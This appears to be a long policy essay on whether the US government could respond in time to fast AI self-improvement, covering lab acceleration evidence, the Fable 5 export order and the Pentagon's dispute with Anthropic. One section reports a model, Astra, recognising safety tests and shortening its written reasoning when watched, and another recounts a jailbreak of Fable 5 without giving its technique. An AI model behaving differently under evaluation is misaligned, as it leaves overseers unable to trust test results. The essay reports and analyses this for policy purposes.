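These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The August update admits that the project had been unclear about this, with some forecasters allowing for slowdowns and others not. The project then chose to predict what would happen if AI were developed as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention. The forecasts can therefore help estimate how much time governments would have, but a 2027 date is not evidence that Washington would fail to use that time.

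### Has the acceleration begun?

By late 2026 the three leading American developers had each published evidence on whether AI was speeding up their own research, but the evidence conflicted.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration across its research as a whole. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but engineers handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company also based its judgement on a survey of only 12 senior leaders and specialists. That same week, Google's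 co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, and in late November the head of DeepMind credited such self-improvement with its recent gains. An official trying to judge in autumn 2026 whether Google's research was accelerating would have found support for either answer in the company's own statements.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. People were still in charge of the research, but METR's best guess was that AI accounted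 for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' output. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, then better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast:

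(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Cotra raises the required speed-up to about 10 times, because the easiest discoveries get used up sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were getting about 12 times as much done. The two figures are strikingly close, but this should not carry much weight, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If compute mattered twice as much as labour, the same reasoning would require a speed-up of 8 to 27 times.

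OpenAI's evidence concerned pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* of how well its base models predict a fixed set of unseen text. Log-perplexity, the measure used, falls as predictions improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

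Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear once models reach a level between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Groundbreaking mathematical results began with an OpenAI model at about 0.76. At the old rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months, which would give Congress time to pass a law. At the new rate it would take less than five months, barely enough time for an agency to set up a review.

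That calculation extends a trend that is less than a year old. The measure also has gaps. Its test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and Anthropic's chief science officer notes in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A steeper curve also doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

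Other data from OpenAI show much slower change in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures undermine the forecasts. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmarks implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that are tidier than real work and that a computer can mark. Naam's objection is a good one for OpenAI and Google, but there is little basis for applying it to Anthropic, which had not published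 comparable data.

The evidence shows that AI is speeding up research substantially at one developer and probably to some degree at another, while people still direct the work at all three. It does not show that a takeoff is under way. The jump in the forecasts to 2027 rests more on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than on anything else, and METR explains at the start of the report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

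### What officials can see

By autumn 2026, the best models Anthropic had deployed internally were well ahead of its products. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, and all were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November. An official who judged Anthropic by its products would have been about four months behind, which is longer than an entire fast takeoff.

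The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for testing these models for the US government. Developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot make them hand over a model or stop using one. Even naming its partners has proved politically awkward. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department posted a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but the page disappeared shortly afterward. The 30-day review that the White House set up in June is tied to a model's release, so it does not cover models that companies keep for their own use.

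Khan's clause-by-clause analysis of the framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 explains why new powers alone would not solve this. The framework would have required a CAISI evaluation before each release, but CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. The requirement would therefore have been only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. The government has classified intelligence, secure computers and specialists in cyber, biological and nuclear threats. But it lacks access to the models, the most advanced testing methods and the developers' own experts, and it has no ready way to share its secrets with the testers.

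There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's framework would have had CAISI develop one later with the companies it would be measuring. Until a measure exists, a rule that requires developers to report recursive self-improvement leaves each company to decide whether it has anything to report. Anthropic's own threshold shows how hard this is to judge. The company planned to take extra precautions once AI made its progress twice as fast as its fastest earlier sustained rate. In August it did not believe it had reached that threshold, and around the start of November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, reading METR's report a few days later, thought Anthropic had already done so.

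Outside assessors can narrow the gap, but so far they work on the companies' terms. Anthropic invited METR and could redact any non-public information. METR could say only that information had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access remains at the companies' discretion, and quotes a sceptic who thought the published report was "missing too much". The redactions are a bigger problem for Congress and the public than for the executive branch, which could get the redacted evidence confidentially if the company chose to share it.

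The inquiry also took 11 weeks, which would use up more than 40% of a six-month takeoff and leave too little time for a new executive process. Waiting for statistical certainty could take longer. DeepMind had about six months of data showing its index rising 30% faster than before, but could not rule out chance. A real takeoff would produce a bigger change that would show up sooner, but officials who insist on proof will still lose some time waiting for it.

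The events of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to notice faster AI progress. METR traces Anthropic's faster progress back to October 2025, and the public learned about it 13 months later, in November 2026. Cotra and Denain date the bend in OpenAI's curve to February 2026, nine months before OpenAI published the data. Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can tell that a curve has bent until several more data points come in. Officials may have learned more in private, but if they took nine months to notice a six-month takeoff, it would have ended three months earlier.

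### When models recognise a test

Even an evaluator with enough staff and full access has to be able to trust its results, and this has become harder. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the 80,000 Hours host Luisa Rodriguez describes researchers' safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only because of the test. One of the main checks on a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but Astra wrote much less when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

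The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects methods for auditing models to become less reliable and models to get better at telling when someone is testing or training them.

A model that recognises when it is being tested undermines the part of a government's response that looks easiest to speed up. Officials could hire more testers and require every developer to submit its models, and still receive a reassuring report on a model that had recognised the test. Their reaction time would then have no upper limit, because the sign they were waiting for might never appear. Evidence from outside testing would matter more, such as records of what a model did in real use, figures for the compute a company uses on experiments, or accounts from staff who are free to speak to officials.

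### What the crisis games can show

Nobody has governed through a takeoff, so some researchers have asked people to act one out. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when writing *AI 2027*. In another game, Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies over a series of turns, choosing research projects, adopting policies and negotiating. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reviews 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises in which participants play senior officials meeting once a crisis is under way.

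Games like these are good at exposing decisions that nobody has prepared for. For example, a player who wants to halt a training run has to say who gives the order, under what authority and to whom. The games can also show how negotiations between governments and companies go wrong.

Wargames are poor evidence on whether a government could act in time. The designers decide how much happens in each turn, so they largely decide in advance how fast the government reacts. An exercise that begins with officials already at the table leaves out the time they would take to notice the crisis. Players in a game about AI know that the crisis will involve AI, whereas real officials would be dealing with several other emergencies and arguing about whether this was one at all. The players also risk nothing, whereas a real president would have to consider the effect on the stock market.

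### What has to exist beforehand

Officials have already had much general warning. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In October, iXBT reports, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind whom the firm Gladstone AI interviewed for a report expected full recursive self-improvement in 3 to 12 months, and thought it could come sooner unless government intervention slowed it. Some of the people closest to the work evidently do not assume that the government will act too late to matter.

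Officials still lack specific warning of which company is about to cross which threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the government needs better information about automated research, and more people able to interpret it, before any decision to slow down. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. But they think their preferred approach, which sets danger thresholds in advance and moves companies' resources away from the riskiest research when one is crossed, will be impossible without preparation now. They estimate that AI's abilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If that continued for the 18 months that a statute might take, software abilities would grow about sixfold and cybersecurity abilities about twelvefold.

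A government that hurries can also prepare in the wrong order. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state AI laws, some of them already in force, years before the federal standards meant to replace them are ready. If a takeoff began during that gap, officials would have fewer powers and less information than if Congress had done nothing.

The "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher favour would also have to exist in advance. In May 2025 they could still treat as research questions what the emergency plan should contain, both for governments and for AI projects, and how much governments should be able to see of private development. By November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had been head of safety at CAISI, thought there was too little time to build the means of stopping while development continued at full speed. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues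 that developers should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. Under the reaction-time condition, slowing down would lengthen the time left, which Christiano proposes because he doubts that the time needed to react can be shortened quickly enough.

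## Orders against a single company

A government acting within days of noticing a takeoff would have to use powers it already held. American officials used two such powers in 2026, both against Anthropic. In February and March, the Pentagon cut the company out of its supply chain after a contract dispute, and in June the Commerce Department used export-control law to take its two newest models off the market. Neither step needed a new law or a judge's permission. The June order is the closer precedent for a takeoff because it concerned a leading developer's newest product and took effect the same night.

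### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards to block dangerous requests, especially for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who used Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Officials were already uneasy about Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to get an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned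 release and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, set off the crisis. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, while testing Fable 5, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, added that the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models were worrying. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

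The rest happened on Friday 12 June.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | By a company source's account, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details |
| 5:21 pm | A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requires a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, may use either model |
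| About 10 pm | Anthropic has switched both models off for everyone |

Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, but he had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that evening. The company therefore locked out Americans too. The shutdown came less than two days after Jassy spoke with Bessent.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave the administration's version that weekend. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a reluctant last resort after Amodei refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told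 Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or started on a repair instead of dismissing the finding.

In its statement that night, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also doubted that any developer could make a model immune to every jailbreak, and argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would therefore rule out every developer's next release.

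Eighteen days later the company published more detail. Its first statement had left out that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The two sides agree on most of the events. A partner found a way past the safeguards, officials wanted the model withdrawn, and Anthropic kept it running. They disagree about how dangerous the finding was, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from people Anthropic showed the Amazon report to. One of those people, the security specialist Katie Moussouris, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the researchers had found.

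The government never published an assessment to counter this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view before the order, Lutnick acted against the judgement of the department's own specialists, but it may have reached that view only afterwards.

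### The price of getting back online

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled on Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed blocked. Because the version with fewer safeguards came back first, officials evidently cared more about who was using the model than about how well its safeguards worked.

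Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also refused more harmless coding requests than before.

The 18-day restriction on two of Anthropic's products also led to continuing obligations for the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside them, and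 a share of its computing power for government research.

### Is using a model an export?

Since nothing left the country in the ordinary sense, the order depended on a chain of legal steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports that bear on national security. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does so under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology", including information, as well as physical goods.
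2. The bureau can put a single company under a licence requirement by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler testified that it also needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It does not apply to permanent residents.
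4. A person who uses a model over the internet receives controlled technology.

Officials had long relied on the first three steps, but the fourth was new. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) notes that the June letter was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the order at least "plausible" on its face. His argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Model weights are the clearest case, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary customers. A model's answers are a harder case. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some answers about cyberattacks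 might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them. Remote access to the model is the weakest case. Officials have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already applied.

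Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes further, drawing on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published the day after Rozenshtein's article came out. Lutnick had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign national. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

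The essay's main objection is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights, design or source code. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. The bureau had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

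Commerce could argue that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a competitor could rebuild it through distillation. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations apply the "deemed export" rule only to the source code, not to the finished program. It would be odd, then, to treat access to a model as a release because a rival could rebuild the technology from its answers.

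Other legal options looked no better. The Biden administration had created a category for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but Trump's officials rescinded the rule in May 2025. Sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", a term that might cover a model's answers.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein was judging the law that Commerce had probably used, before outsiders could read the letter, and also doubted that remote use was an export. Both accept that weights are technology. The legally safest order would therefore cover only the weights. It would not restrict public use, but it would bar foreign employees from handling the model inside the laboratory, which during a takeoff could disrupt a developer's plans more than losing its customers would.

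A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that cloud access is not a release. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had settled these legal questions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within five hours.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

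The June order applied to a company already in conflict with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Much of the public information about that conflict comes from the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control). These two "red lines"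 existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

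Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, because it implied that the military needed a product from a company it considered a security risk.

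### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president wide authority to direct private industry for national defence. Congress renews it for limited periods, and the extension in force during the dispute ran through September 2026. President Biden had already used its information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which has much stronger powers to compel companies.

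The most familiar of these is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. A priority order for AI would give the Pentagon first access to the same product that everyone else buys. According to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article from Marine Corps University, the Defense Department places about 300,000 priority orders a year. Nobody seriously disputes this power. If a developer were short of computing power, such an order could delay its other customers or its own research.

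Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian buyers. A broad reading might let a president decide how a developer divides its data centres between training, sales and military work. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so nobody knows how far a court would let a president use it.

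*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, separates two demands Hegseth might have had in mind. One was for the same Claude without the contractual limits. The government would call this an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic would reply that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no other version. Neither side was certain to win, but Rozenshtein thought the government had the better chance because the allocation power is broad.

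The other demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly oblige a company to make something it does not already supply. By default, the Act's regulations let a company refuse such an order. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether the government may make a company build a system that expresses values the company rejects. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the Act.

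A government could therefore probably make a developer give it access to an existing model, but would face a serious legal fight if it ordered the company to train a different one. The government may not need to win that fight, because refusing an order under the Act is a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expected a company to comply under protest and go to court immediately, and thought a credible threat might be enough to change its behaviour.

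### One dispute, two rulings

Anthropic refused, and Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 pm on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. Agencies began blocking Claude the same day. The Pentagon sent formal notices under two statutes the following week. On the morning Anthropic received them, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, was still emailing draft contract language and writing that the two sides were "very close".

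Anthropic challenged the notices in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other, largely because of how the statutes were worded.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
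| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memorandum, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The main concern in it was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with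 Anthropic.

The appeals court considered a different question under the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority also accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked.

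The courts were looking at different stages of the technology. A model already running on Pentagon computers does not change, so Anthropic cannot sabotage it from outside. But the Pentagon will want the next model, and Anthropic decides how to train that one. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm. That argument applies to every AI developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

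The two courts disagreed on the First Amendment. Lin thought that officials' words showed a wish to make an example of Anthropic. The appeals majority noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision had become public by early December. The Pentagon has not changed its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). The ban covers contractors' work for the department but not their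 other business, though some may stop using Claude altogether because the two are hard to separate.

Anthropic survived the designation, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when its shares started trading. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using its Mythos model in April, while the Pentagon was defending the ban in court.

### How the orders worked

Courts could not keep up with either order. Judge Lin's judgment came six months to the day after the February posts, and five days before the Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude from its systems. A six-month takeoff that began with Trump's post would have ended the day she ruled. Judges can suspend an order while they consider it, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to do so, weighing military needs in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." An order against one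 company is easier to defend because the harm looks small beside national security, even when the company is one of the few that could bring about a takeoff.

The speed of the June order is good evidence that officials can decide on and carry out a restriction in a couple of days, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a takeoff in time. Fable 5 was on public sale, Amazon was testing it, and Amazon's chief executive was on the phone with the White House. A model that Anthropic deployed only internally would have had no outside testers to report a fault. The decision was also quick because the NSA and others had wanted controls for some time. The order worked because Anthropic ran the model on its own and its partners' servers and obeyed.

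Neither case gave other developers a rule to follow. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, but nobody published a way to measure that level. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the conditions for lifting it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether other models with similar abilities faced the same test, and whether Commerce had skipped the consultation that Congress requires before officials treat something as a controlled emerging technology. Kessler told the House in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they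 stayed outside the voluntary review Trump had set up on 2 June.

For a developer, that amounts to a licensing system without published conditions, where the only way to find out whether a model is acceptable is to ask the government.

The government also acted against one company at a time, which makes it hard to tell a security judgement from a grudge. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that officials left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone although the same jailbreak worked on it. Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But concern about capability also fits the evidence fairly well, since officials thought Mythos-class models were more capable than anything else on sale. Later in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about capability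 and not only about Anthropic. Both motives probably played a part, so a developer planning for intervention has to consider its standing with the administration as well as the abilities of its models.

In a takeoff, an order that stopped only the leading company might just change which company builds the most powerful AI first. If the leader was more careful than the company behind it, the order would make things worse.

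The June order also had effects beyond its purpose. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and some European lawmakers took the shutdown as a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The most damaging effect for Anthropic may have been on its own staff. Under the deemed-export rule, foreign employees without permanent residence could not lawfully use the models they were working on, and Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault that worried the government. Commerce seems to have recognised the problem, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June, two weeks after the order, specifically exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

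Suppose that 600 of a developer's 2,000 researchers are foreign nationals without permanent residence, and that its newest model does most of the research under the researchers' supervision. A similar order would remove almost a third of the people checking the model's work without stopping the model. Without a plan, the company would have to choose immediately between pausing its research and continuing with fewer supervisors.

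## Licensing, waiting periods and bans

The June order left developers guessing which models the government would accept. General rules are more predictable because they apply to every frontier developer and companies can read them in advance. How much a general rule matters in a takeoff depends on whether it applies before a company trains a model, while the company uses the model internally, or when it releases the model to customers. Recursive self-improvement happens during internal deployment. If a rule applied only at release, a company could go through several generations of models, each helping to build the next, before it had to show officials any of them.

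### What already applies

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter period. The order expressly gives officials no authority to require licences or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

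The review comes just before release, so it delays a developer's sales but not its research. If a company gave the government the full 30 days, it could use the model throughout that time to help build its successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise distinguishes holding models back from the public, which does not slow the growth of their abilities, from limiting compute or automated research, which does.

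Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers training as well as release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to access systems without permission. An internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks that team's work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and its signatories agreed only that turning these steps into law might make sense "over time". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company must also find its own auditor, and there is no common testing method.

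On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will set up internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The accord was therefore still mostly plans in early December. If an auditor found something alarming in a model used only inside a company, that company alone would decide how to respond.

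The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the administration's side of the work. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI has a 120-day deadline, which falls around the start of February.

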